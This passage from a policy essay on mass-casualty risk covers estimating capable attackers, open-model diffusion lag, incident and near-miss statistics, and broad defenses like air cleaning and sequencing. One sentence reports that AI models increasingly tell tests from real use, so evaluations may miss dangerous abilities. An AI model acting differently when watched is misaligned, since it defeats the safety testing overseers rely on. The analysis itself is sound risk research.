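In the model, halving the chance that people try is as useful as halving the number who are able. But Bostrom thinks halving the apocalyptic residual would plausibly cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 percent.

His reason is that nobody knows how destructive a future weapon will be. One attacker might be enough to devastate civilization, or it might take thousands. He suggests treating each order of magnitude for the number of attackers needed as about equally likely. Suppose that 10,000 people are both willing and able to attack. Removing half of them prevents devastation only if it takes between 5,000 and 10,000 attackers. That range covers about 0.3 ($\log_{10} 2$) of the four orders of magnitude between 1 and 10,000, so halving the number of attackers helps in about 7.5 percent of the cases in which 10,000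 would have been enough.

In the actor-count model, making attempts less likely reduces risk much more when few actors can cause mass casualties. With 10,000 such actors, halving the chance that each one tries lowers the risk over a century from 9.5 percent to 4.9 percent. With ten million, it lowers the risk over just ten years only from 99.995 percent to 99.3 percent. Measures aimed at willing attackers are therefore most useful early, while few actors have the capability. Bostrom makes a similar point about a dangerous technique that at first works only in certain laboratories. Screening job applicants there more closely could reduce the risk for a few years and give governments time to prepare a more lasting solution.

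### Counting without a census

People able to cause mass casualties will not identify themselves, so analysts have to estimate their number indirectly. One approach is to count people with relevant skills. Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. The papers listed about 1.56 million different author names, of which almost 180,000 appeared on at least five papers. If all 180,000 people were able to end civilization and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so each year, civilization's median survival time would be under 40 years.

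That is much too pessimistic as a description of the present. Sotos accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms than publish on genetics, and publishing does not give anyone a weapon or a way to deliver it. His count is more useful as a rough measure of how many people might become able to cause mass casualties if other obstacles disappeared.

A panel of experts could narrow the estimate. Its members would separately estimate how many people have each scarce skill and how many have the complete set, giving ranges instead of single figures. They should publish only the totals, because a detailed list of missing skills would help attackers.

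AI could enable people who lack those skills to cause mass casualties. Researchers can measure this with a trial in which novices attempt a harmless task that needs similar skills, half with an AI model and half with only ordinary internet access. The existing evidence is less direct. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. This is weaker evidence than showing that novices succeed with AI. The report also finds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so tests may miss dangerous abilities.

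Small trials leave a wide range of estimates for the number of capable actors. If none of 100 novices completes the task, their true success rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Among ten million people with similar training, that would be 300,000 capable actors. Researchers can learn more by recording the step at which most novices fail, since that step limits the number who succeed.

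Prices show whether AI ability is becoming affordable to more actors. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model that scored 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, another model matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

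The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest just after AI first reaches that level, at about 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls less than fivefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

Roodman and Bye caution that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. Physical inputs may also fall in price much more slowly than AI. In their comparison, the price of AI fell 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries. If an attack needs \$100,000 worth of AI and \$50,000 worth of equipment, and the price of AI falls 13-fold each year, then after two years the AI costs about \$600 but the attack still costs over \$50,000. Further declines in the price of AI would hardly change how many people could afford the attack. The price and availability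 of the equipment would then be the better signpost.

Analysts should also count the actors that lack only one thing they need to cause mass casualties. If 200 actors are already able and another 50,000 lack only a skill that AI may soon supply, one new model could raise the number of able actors about 250-fold, and a chart of that number would look flat until it did.

### How long a restricted capability stays restricted

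New AI abilities usually appear first in closed models, which companies run on their own computers. These companies can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. Anyone with enough computing power can run and modify an open model, because its developer has published its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The *diffusion lag* is the time between an ability appearing in closed models and appearing in open ones.

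In cybersecurity, the best open models are only months behind the best closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimated the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. The best open model scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, compared with 171 for the best closed models, which placed it between closed models from March and April. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older open models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The two organizations use different tests, so Epoch AI's higher figure does not show that the lag has started growing again.

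The lag in general ability may be even shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated a lag of 93 days for the leading open model on December 3, 2026. Models that run on an ordinary personal computer are further behind, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best of them trailed by a year or less. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which the open model GLM-5.2 was a few months behind leading closed models on biology and cybersecurity tasks and refused none of the risky ones.

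If open models lag closed ones by six months, a government that waits for a closed model to show a dangerous ability has about six months before anyone can download a model with the same ability. If its response takes two years, its trigger has to be some weaker ability that closed models reach about 18 months before the dangerous one.

Governments can't reverse the spread of an open model by withdrawing its license, because people keep the copies they have downloaded. The Decoder quotes AISI's warning that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse." Better defenses can still reduce the number of actors able to cause mass casualties by making the same tools less effective.

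### A release that partly limited the spread

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced an open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, after removing material about cyberattacks from its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test of the ability to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
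| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3 percent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81 percent |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7 percent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5 percent |

Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company removed security-related material from two stages of training but kept general coding tasks. The removal canceled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Much of the ability to attack software evidently comes with the ability to write it, so a developer can't completely remove the first and keep the second.

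Moonshot said it aimed to avoid extending what AI can do in cyberattacks. The company says its model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. A rule like this preserves a lag but sets no maximum, so the level Moonshot would accept for an open release rises as closed models improve.

The limit probably had little effect on the number of people able to carry out an attack, because anyone who wanted more help could use DeepSeek's model instead. The least restrictive developer largely determines how many people have access. A voluntary limit therefore works only if every capable developer adopts it, which is a reason to put a particularly dangerous ability under central control. The central authority would still have to act before the first open release.

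### A warning from nuclear forecasts

The number of capable actors can also stop growing. At a news conference in March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said that unless negotiations succeeded, there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. More than half a century later, Bostrom counted nine, and partly credited treaties and other efforts to stop the weapons from spreading.

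Kennedy's forecast was conditional, so the outcome does not prove that he misjudged what would have happened without those efforts. But anyone who expected 20 nuclear powers would have been badly wrong. Many states that could have built a bomb chose not to, so technical ability alone was a poor guide to how many would. A world government set up in 1963 to deal with 20 expected nuclear powers would have brought its own dangers, and narrower measures were enough to keep the number far lower.

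The nuclear example is less reassuring about technologies that individuals can use. Governments can sign treaties and admit inspectors, and they fear retaliation. Bombs also require material that is difficult and expensive to produce, while people can copy software at almost no cost. Forecasters should therefore name the obstacles they expect to remain, and revise their forecasts as soon as one disappears.

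## Incident rates, near misses and the statistics of rare disasters

An attack often persuades a parliament to reorganize a country's security, while an estimate of how many people could cause mass casualties rarely does, because people can see the damage from an attack without trusting anyone's model. But incidents are poor evidence about the worst events, which are so rare that the record may not contain any.

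### What a quiet record can rule out

Suppose catastrophes strike independently of one another at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year. The number in $n$ years then follows a *Poisson distribution*, the standard model for counts of independent events, and the chance of seeing none is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest rate that a quiet record leaves open at 95 percent confidence:

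$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in *n* trials, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise call an operation safe because no patient has yet suffered a particular complication. After 300 operations without that complication, its true rate could still be 1 percent.

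By the same rule, 80 years without a catastrophe cannot exclude a catastrophe rate of 3.75 percent a year. Excluding a rate of 0.1 percent a year would take about 3,000 years without one, and confirming that a society had met the earlier target of 1 percent a century would take 30,000.

The rule also assumes that the risk stays constant. If a new tool spread three years ago, only the years since then count, and three years without a catastrophe are too few to rule out a rate of one a year. A sudden rise in risk might also go unnoticed. If the annual risk jumped from 0.1 to 1 percent, there would still be a 74 percent chance of no catastrophe in the next 30 years.

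Treating an upper bound as a best estimate can mislead, though. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95 percent bounds for caution may backfire when people base decisions on them. In the earlier illustrations, a central authority has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe. A government that used the upper bound of 3.75 percent as the plural world's annual risk would conclude that the authority was safer, although the same quiet record also fits a risk of zero. If the authority's risk were set at its upper bound too, the authority would look worse than the plural world, because 30 years of good behavior could not rule out a risk of nearly 10 percent a year.

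The paper recommends combining the record with everything else people know. Suppose experts start out thinking that disaster rates of 0.1 and 3 percent a year are equally likely. After 80 years without a disaster, the higher rate has only a 9 percent chance of being correct, and the average estimate of the yearly risk is about 0.4 percent. The absence of disasters is therefore some evidence of safety, but the estimate depends heavily on the rates the experts considered at the start.

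The absence of past disasters is harder to interpret when a disaster would leave nobody to record it. If 1,000 civilizations each had a 3 percent yearly risk of extinction, about 90 would remain after 80 years, and historians in all of them would find a perfect safety record. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a civilization-destroying invention because "We have just been lucky." Philosophers disagree about how survivors should allow for this selection effect. The effect matters only for the very worst disasters. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 percent of the world's population, which would still leave billions of people to record it.

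### Smaller incidents

Common incidents give much better statistics than rare disasters. If a society averages five serious attacks a year, it has about a 3 percent chance of seeing ten or more in any one year. An alarm set at ten attacks a year would therefore have nearly an even chance of going off at least once in 20 years, even if the underlying danger never changed.

Counting attacks over several years makes a change in the rate easier to detect. At five attacks a year, officials should expect about 15 in three years, with only a 2 percent chance of 24 or more. If the true rate has doubled to ten a year, that chance rises to almost 90 percent. Officials could therefore detect a doubling of common attacks in three years, but a doubling of a 0.1 percent risk could go undetected for centuries. Real attacks also cluster because attackers copy one another, so the alarm level should be somewhat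 higher than the Poisson model suggests.

### Heavy tails

How well small attacks predict catastrophic ones depends on how attack sizes are distributed. The sizes of wars and terrorist attacks have a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which most events are small and a few are enormously larger. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines that Americans' heights followed this kind of distribution, with their average unchanged. About 180 million people would be 17 centimeters tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who measured people one by one would see a long run of tiny people and might reasonably conclude that giants did not exist.

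The best-known heavy-tailed distribution is the *power law*, in which the share of events of at least size $x$ is proportional to $x^{-(\alpha-1)}$. A smaller $\alpha$ means very large events are more common. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, put $\alpha$ at about 2.4 for terrorist attacks that killed at least ten people, so raising the death threshold tenfold makes attacks about 25 times rarer. For large wars Clauset finds 1.53, so the same increase makes wars only about 3.4 times rarer.

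Clauset and Woodard tested whether the attacks of September 11, 2001 were a statistical outlier, using data on 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007. They removed the attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people. The largest remaining attack killed about 500. They then fitted several heavy-tailed curves to the remaining data and to thousands of random resamples of it, and calculated the chance of at least one attack as large as the one they had removed. The chance was 11, 19, 30 or 35 percent, depending on the curve. The data were not enough to determine which curve was right, so the estimates differed by a factor of about three.

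They also made forecasts for 2012 to 2021:

| Deadly attacks a year | Chance of at least one attack as large as the one on New York |
|---|---|
| 400 | 4 to 12 percent |
| 2,000 | 19 to 46 percent |
| 10,000 | 64 to 94 percent |

No attack of that size followed, but this hardly tests the forecasts, because even at 2,000 attacks a year, a decade without one that large was more likely than not. The table still suggests that a society can learn something about large attacks by counting small ones, provided the same process produces both.

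Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that other statisticians questioned the condition that terrorist attacks are independent and drawn from one unchanging distribution. Clauset and Woodard agree that this could not hold over very long periods, partly because technology changes. Extending their power law to 1.2 billion deaths, about 15 percent of humanity, gives a yearly chance far below one in a million, assuming 2,000 attacks a year. That figure is not reassuring, because the curve mostly describes bombs, guns and fires. A weapon that let one person kill millions would give the distribution a new tail, which could not be estimated from past bombings.

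### How long a peace must last

The record of wars is longer. Clauset analyzed 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, and defined a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths. A large war began every 2.7 years on average from 1914 to 1939, but only every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. Many people see this "long peace" as proof that nuclear deterrence, trade or international institutions have made war less likely.

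To test that belief, he simulated histories in which the danger never changed, keeping the real starting dates and drawing each war's size at random from the record. Most of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as peaceful as the one after 1940. He then extended the peaceful pattern into the future. It had to last about another 100 years before 95 percent of the simulated histories had more large wars than it did. Even with no large wars after 2003, this would have taken only a few decades less. University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018) gives a range of 100 to 140 years from an earlier version of the work. If the danger is constant, the chance of a war at least as deadly in battle as the Second World War is 43 percent per century.

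Clauset leaves open whether anything has changed. His test uses only the dates and sizes of large wars, and there have been so few that it could easily miss a moderate improvement. He accepts in Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* that a model that included who fought, where and why might need less time to detect a change.

Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) did find changes using a different method. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, they searched records that also include civil wars for dates when the pattern of deaths shifted, without assuming that any existed, and found shifts in the 1830s and around 1910, 1950 and 1994. The two studies reach different conclusions about whether war follows one constant pattern, but an unusually violent period from 1910 to 1950, followed by a return to something more normal, would fit much of both. When Fagan and colleagues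 first tested methods on artificial data containing one known change, most of the methods missed it, so some caution about the dates is reasonable.

The records are also incomplete. Historians commonly put the deaths in China's 19th-century Taiping Rebellion at about 20 million, but the main database lists only about 111,000 battle deaths, all from the rebellion's second phase. War is one of the best-documented kinds of disaster, yet after almost two centuries of data, specialists still disagree about whether its frequency has changed. A government that switched arrangements only after a statistically significant rise in catastrophes would therefore have to wait for generations.

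### Near misses

A *near miss* is an event that would have become a disaster if one more safeguard had failed. A *precursor* is any earlier step toward a disaster, such as the theft of a dangerous material. Both are more common than disasters, so people can count them. They are connected to the risk by

$$\text{disasters per year} = \text{near misses per year} \times \text{chance that the last safeguard fails}.$$

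With 20 near misses a year and a safeguard that fails once in 1,000 times, the risk of disaster is 2 percent a year. Excluding a risk of that size directly would take 150 years without a disaster, but a doubling in near misses would be noticeable within a year or two.

A count of near misses is not enough to establish how large the risk is. Suppose the safeguard held in all 300 near misses over 15 years. By the rule of three, it could still fail up to 1 percent of the time, which at 20 near misses a year allows up to 0.2 disasters a year. Fifteen years without a disaster give the same bound even if nobody counts the near misses. The count becomes more useful when people also test the safeguard separately. If it passes 3,000 realistic trials without failing, its failure rate is probably below 0.1 percent and the risk below 2 percent a year. This works only if the safeguard performs as well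 in a real attack as in a trial.

It can also be hard to tell whether a rise in near misses is good or bad news. If the police foil 80 plots this year after foiling 40 last year, there are at least two explanations:

| | Plots last year | Plots this year | Plots the police missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attackers | 100 | 200 | Up from 60 to 120 |
| Better policing | 100 | 100 | Down from 60 to 20 |

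The first explanation is a reason to worry about pluralistic security, while the second is a reason to trust it. To tell which explanation is correct, officials need an independent estimate of how many plots the police missed.

### Software flaws in 2026

Computer security has the most detailed counts of precursors. A software flaw is a precursor of a break-in, and researchers register the flaws they find in public catalogs. By mid-November 2026, VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 new flaws for the year, over twice the 2025 total, and it credits AI with helping to find most of them (Loupia 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 percent (Cornelißen 2026, *100.000 CVEs*).

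Other organizations count differently. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) gives figures from Cisco Talos, a security research unit, for the US government's list of exploited flaws. Google's researchers found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

| Measure | Change from 2025 to 2026 | What affects it |
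|---|---|---|
| Flaws recorded | More than doubled | How hard people search, and who may register a flaw |
| Share that attackers exploit | Steady near 1.4 percent | Both attacks and searching |
| New entries on the US government's list | Up 37 percent | Attacks, and how many the government confirms |
| Exploited flaws per month, Google's count | Up about 67 percent | Attacks, and how many Google notices |
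| Median time from publication to exploitation | Down from 120 to 80 days | Mostly attackers' speed |

The first row is weak evidence of danger, because most of the flaws probably existed already and finding them gives defenders a chance to fix them. Hinton reports that Microsoft's October updates covered 1,415 flaws, only one of which attackers had exploited. The total also grew because more organizations are now allowed to register flaws. The website Zero Day Clock therefore shows recorded and exploited flaws as two separate counts, never as a ratio.

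The problem can worsen even if the share of flaws exploited stays at 1.4 percent, because the same share of twice as many flaws means about twice as many exploited ones. Cornelißen counts 1,363 exploited flaws so far in 2026. The share may still rise, since attackers have had little time to use flaws published in the autumn. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, as of July, attackers had exploited about 1 percent of the flaws discovered by AI, and that a VulnCheck researcher concluded AI was so far helping research more than exploitation.

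None of these figures measures harm. Attackers may use one flaw against a single shop and another against thousands of hospitals, yet each flaw adds one to the count. For pluralistic security, it would be more useful to know how many people lost an essential service and for how long.

Better detection can also look like more crime. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) notes that the security company became a new source for VulnCheck's catalog in 2025, and that VulnCheck named it among the sources with the most notable increases in first reports of exploitation. Other catalogs miss attacks. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes decoy computers that VulnCheck placed in seven countries to imitate medical record systems. In 23 days, the decoys recorded over 1,000 attacks on eight flaws, and none of those flaws was in the US government's catalog.

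Decoys could help track attack rates without relying on victims' reports. If testers run the same number of decoys in the same places every year, a rise in attacks on the decoys can't come from victims becoming more willing to report. But attackers may learn to recognize decoys, and decoys attract only attackers who search widely for targets, so attacks on decoys would be one signpost among several.

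### When a law changes the count

Data on harm from AI are sparser. Bengio and colleagues find that criminal uses of AI-generated content, such as fraud and blackmail, are well documented, but that systematic data on their frequency and severity remain limited.

New laws will make some AI incidents easier to count. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

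These duties will also make new incident counts hard to compare with older ones. If companies used to disclose 20 percent of their incidents and now report 80 percent, the count quadruples with no change in safety. A 72-hour deadline probably brings in more false alarms, because companies will not have finished investigating. The same incident may also appear in both states' records. Analysts should treat the first year or two under each law as a new baseline. They could also ask companies to apply the new definitions to their older internal records, which would show how much of the rise comes from changes in reporting.

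### Warning shots

A *warning shot* is a survivable disaster alarming enough to change policy. In what he calls the optimistic version of his "easy nukes" thought experiment, Bostrom expects the loss of a few cities to create the political will for drastic controls, but that isn't enough to prevent further destruction. Governments confiscate glass and batteries, but people hide some, and many more cities burn despite police raids and summary executions.

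Real history gives less reason to expect even the political will. Hiroshima and Nagasaki were vivid warnings. Afterward, many of the scientists who had built the bomb favored international control of atomic energy, but Bostrom notes that their views carried little weight. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later, and an arms race followed.

People may overreact to one vivid warning shot or be falsely reassured by a long period without one. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI policy, in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable.

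How much one event should change people's minds depends on what they expected. A single catastrophe in 80 years is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with any rate from about 0.03 to 7 percent a year, so by itself it leaves the rate very uncertain. But one catastrophe would justify a large change of mind among the experts discussed earlier, who were choosing between rates of 0.1 and 3 percent. If it struck just after their 80 quiet years, the probability of the higher rate would rise from 9 to 75 percent, and their estimate of the yearly risk would rise about sixfold.

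By contrast, anyone who had studied the data from before September 11 would have had little reason to revise their estimate of the risk after the attacks, because Clauset and Woodard obtained a similar risk when they used only those data. The attacks shocked people even though the earlier data already suggested that such an event was fairly likely.

Officials can reduce both errors by writing down in advance how often they expect incidents of each size. Suppose they expect an attack that kills at least 100 people once every two years, and one that kills at least 1,000 once every 50 years. The chance of at least one larger attack in the first decade is 18 percent, so a single one would be no reason to reorganize security. The chance of two or more is less than 2 percent, so if that happened, officials should suspect that their forecast is wrong. The first successful attack with an engineered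 disease would matter far more than either, even if it killed only a dozen people, because it would prove that somebody had acquired an ability that the forecast assumed nobody had.

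## Progress in defenses that work against many threats

Defenders can learn little from past attacks about a weapon nobody has used yet. A *broad-spectrum defense* avoids this problem because it works against a whole class of threats, including ones nobody has identified. For example, a filter that catches tiny particles will catch an airborne virus even if no scientist has seen that virus before.

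Progress in defenses that work against many threats is the strongest evidence a society could have for staying pluralistic, or for returning to pluralism after a period of central control. The owner of a building can clean its air without having to find the attacker in time, as a central authority must, or know the disease, as a vaccine maker must, and gains no power over anyone else by doing so. In the earlier model, such defenses lower the chance $p$ that an attack succeeds for many kinds of attack at once, without the yearly risk $r$ that comes with central control.

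Continuous air cleaning also slows diseases that people spread before they feel ill, as Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics*. They add that general protection does not show attackers which diseases the defenders fear most.

### Four stages of readiness

In tests, HEPA filters, which are dense enough to catch nearly all fine particles, lowered levels of the virus that causes COVID-19 by up to 99 percent. British researchers then gave air purifiers with these filters to 48 nursing homes and compared them with 47 homes that had none. They found no evidence that the purifiers reduced winter respiratory infections, according to CIDRAP News' *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*

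The purifiers may not have cleaned enough air. Staff mostly ran them on the lowest setting because of the noise, and a home counted as compliant if they were in use 20 percent of the time. Two outside experts calculated that the purifiers provided one or two air changes an hour, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends five. The trial is therefore weak evidence against cleaning the air, though it gives good reason to think that a machine can work well in a laboratory and still protect very few people in practice.

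A signpost should keep four stages apart:

- **Shown in a laboratory:** the defense stops the threat under controlled conditions.
- **Shown in the field:** it reduces harm when ordinary people use it.
- **Affordable:** the people who need it can pay to buy, run and maintain it.
- **Widely installed:** it is working in most of the places where harm could occur.

The stages do not always come in this order. Brown University is supporting a plan to put air monitors and portable purifiers in every Montenegrin classroom from grades 1 to 9, although the field evidence for purifiers is still weak. Counting only installed machines would show great progress before anyone knows how many infections they prevent.

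### Cleaner air

Engineers compare air-cleaning methods using *equivalent air changes per hour*. A lamp provides ten if it lowers the amount of live virus as much as ten roomfuls of clean air every hour would. In a well-mixed room with a steady source of virus, the concentration is roughly inversely proportional to the total number of changes per hour, so raising the total from 2 to 26 cuts the concentration by about 92 percent.

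Opening windows can achieve this. Lerner and colleagues cite a study of eight hospitals in which open windows and doors gave a median of 28 air changes an hour. But heating or cooling that much outdoor air is expensive in most climates.

Germicidal ultraviolet light damages the genetic material of viruses and bacteria. In upper-room systems, lamps shine across the space above people's heads while the air circulates through the beam. These systems have delivered the equivalent of 24 air changes an hour against tuberculosis in hospital rooms. In one study, they did so at about a tenth of the cost of ventilation or portable purifiers. They need a ceiling higher than eight feet.

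*Far-ultraviolet light*, or far-UVC, has a shorter wavelength that hardly penetrates living skin and eye cells, so lamps can shine on the air people are breathing. In a test chamber, it provided the equivalent of 35 to 184 air changes an hour against an airborne bacterium, depending on intensity. But covering 1,000 square feet costs \$10,000 to \$20,000 a year, two to three times as much as standard upper-room lamps. In a room test, Memic, Cadnum and Donskey (2025) found both kinds of light similarly effective against an airborne test virus, so far-UVC may offer little extra benefit for its higher cost where ceilings are high enough for upper-room lamps.

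The long-term safety of far-UVC is also uncertain. The only long-term human study that Lerner and colleagues found followed six eye doctors for a year at low doses, with no ill effects. Far-UVC also produces ozone, which can irritate the lungs and create other pollutants.

Field results for ultraviolet light are slightly more encouraging than those for purifiers. In an Australian trial, researchers put lamps in the shared areas of nursing homes and switched them on and off in alternating six-week periods for two years. ASCP's *Germicidal UV Lights In Common Areas Of Long-Term Elder Care Facilities* (2025) gives the main result as 3.81 infections per zone in each period with the lamps on and 4.17 with them off, a difference that could easily be chance. Shoubridge and Rogers (2026), who ran the trial, emphasize in *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care* that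 total infections over the two years were 12.2 percent lower. That difference was statistically significant, but the researchers added this secondary analysis afterward, so it deserves less weight.

A Danish study of far-UVC found a much larger effect. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, report 88 percent fewer hospital-treated infections in a home with lamps in its common rooms. A home that also had lamps in the bedrooms had only 31 percent fewer, which is compatible with no effect. If the lamps caused the reduction, adding more should not have made it smaller. Each setup covered a single home, the researchers did not assign homes at random, and the home with the larger reduction also cleaned its common rooms daily. A company that makes the lamps is among the authors' listed affiliations. Kristensen and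 colleagues call the results preliminary.

Better evidence on far-UVC may be coming. The nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity has awarded about \$1 million in grants to test it, according to UNMC's *Josh Santarpia, PhD, announced as EXHALE award recipient* (2025). Longterm Wiki describes the organization's plan for a large randomized trial in about 50 real-world settings.

The US government is also spending \$150 million on technology for clean indoor air, as Zimmer (2026) reported in the *New York Times*. One team will test sensors in 60 schools so that buildings can respond when a harmful microbe is in the air, according to ARPA-H's *BREATHE research teams kick off efforts to enhance indoor air quality*. Cleaning the air only when a sensor detects a microbe could save energy, but the sensor has to recognize the microbe, so the building would lose its protection against an unknown disease.

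### Protective equipment

A respirator, a close-fitting mask with a filter, cleans the air one person breathes, as a purifier cleans the air in a room. It works outdoors, on a bus or in a building without air-cleaning equipment, but only while somebody wears it. Lerner and colleagues expect many people to refuse if officials ask them to wear masks before an outbreak begins.

A 2024 Blueprint Biosecurity report, quoted by Longterm Wiki, found that the industry could not produce enough protective equipment, so respirators have to be ready in large numbers when an outbreak starts. Pluralistic security depends heavily on the people who keep water, food and electricity flowing. A useful signpost is therefore the share of these workers who have a fitted respirator within reach, rather than the number of masks in a national warehouse.

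### Sequencing that looks for anything

*Metagenomic sequencing* reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, whereas an ordinary disease test looks for a known genetic sequence. Software then searches the sequencing results for human viruses, including new ones. Laboratories can use this method on sewage, which contains traces from people who have never seen a doctor.

The American network CASPER sequences genetic material in wastewater on a fairly large scale, without targeting particular pathogens. It released data from 1,206 samples collected at 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025, according to *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026). SecureBio, a member of the network, reported that CASPER had published 1.3 trillion *reads*, or short stretches of genetic code, by March 2026, and that this was more untargeted wastewater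 data than everyone else combined had put in the main public archive.

Those 1,206 samples average about 45 per site, or one every 16 days, assuming every site operated throughout. A disease that doubles every four days would grow 16-fold between samples. The network has shown that sequencing works in the field, but a national warning system would need more sites and more frequent samples. The Institute for Progress thinks the United States could build a much better system within two to three years, partly because sequencing is getting cheaper.

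Choosing better places to sample could also help. Airplane sewage comes from long-distance travelers, who can carry a new disease around the world quickly. But McLaren (2026) notes in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* that detection can depend more on how much other microbes obscure the virus than on whom officials sample.

Sequencing gives a warning but does not protect anyone. The Center for Health Security (2026) imagines a system that finds an unfamiliar flu-like sequence in the sewage of three large cities. The Center warns that the technology could become "an expensive data generator" unless officials have already agreed who decides what to do.

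### Drugs and vaccines

Most antiviral drugs work against one virus or a few close relatives. A broad antiviral attacks a feature that many viruses share, or blocks a human protein that they all need to multiply. Blocking a human protein is harder to do safely, because the body uses it too.

Broad antivirals are at a much earlier stage than air cleaning. In August 2026 the US government raised a prize for these drugs to \$150 million and named nine early winners, according to ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026). Each team gets \$2.5 million to look for promising compounds against one of two virus families, which include dengue, Zika and chikungunya. No approved broad antiviral exists for these viruses. Even a winning drug would work broadly only within one virus family, so it might not stop an unrelated virus.

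*Ending respiratory infections*, from the \$500 million philanthropic fund Intercept, sets the goal of a shot, spray or pill that prevents over 75 percent of respiratory infections with symptoms, whichever virus causes them. The fund hopes for mid-stage trial results from existing candidates in three to four years, and expects better candidates to take longer than five to seven years. Healthy people would take these products, so regulators will demand large, long trials to rule out even rare harms.

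The same method can produce vaccines against many diseases, even though each vaccine usually protects against only a few. A factory that can switch to a new disease by changing the genetic instructions in each dose helps defend a society even against diseases that do not exist yet. The society still has to identify the disease, test the vaccine and persuade people to take it. Intercept puts the realistic ceiling on uptake at about 60 percent, based on existing vaccines.

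### Software that rules out whole classes of flaws

Many serious software flaws are errors in handling memory. A program written in C can write data past the end of the space set aside for it, and an attacker can sometimes use this to take control. Safer languages such as Rust reject most of these errors before the program runs. This is a broad-spectrum defense because it removes flaws without anyone having to find and fix each one.

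New programs can use a safe language from the start, but replacing the enormous amount of old code is difficult. A water company, for example, may depend on an old control program for decades. The US defense research agency DARPA funds a project called TRACTOR to translate C into Rust automatically, and Bengio and colleagues think AI could make such conversions much more efficient.

Programmers can go further and write a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every possible input, while testing can cover only some inputs. But the proof doesn't protect against flaws in the specification itself. For example, if the specification for a database's access control lets in anyone who has the password, a program proved to meet it will still let in a thief with a stolen password.

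### Measuring cost and coverage

Researchers usually publish laboratory and field results, but affordability and coverage have to be measured deliberately. The measures in this table are proposals, and no government is known to use them as triggers for switching security arrangements.

| Defense | Position in 2026 | Measure of cost | Measure of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air cleaning | Good laboratory results, mixed field results | Yearly cost per person, with power and upkeep | Share of indoor hours that people spend in air cleaned to an agreed standard |
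| Respirators | In use, but too few for a severe outbreak | Cost of supplying one essential worker for a year | Share of essential workers with a fitted one within reach |
| Untargeted sequencing | Working at a small number of sites | Yearly cost per million people monitored | Share of people whose sewage a laboratory sequences every week |
| Broad antivirals | Early drug discovery | Price of one course | Courses in stock per 100 people |
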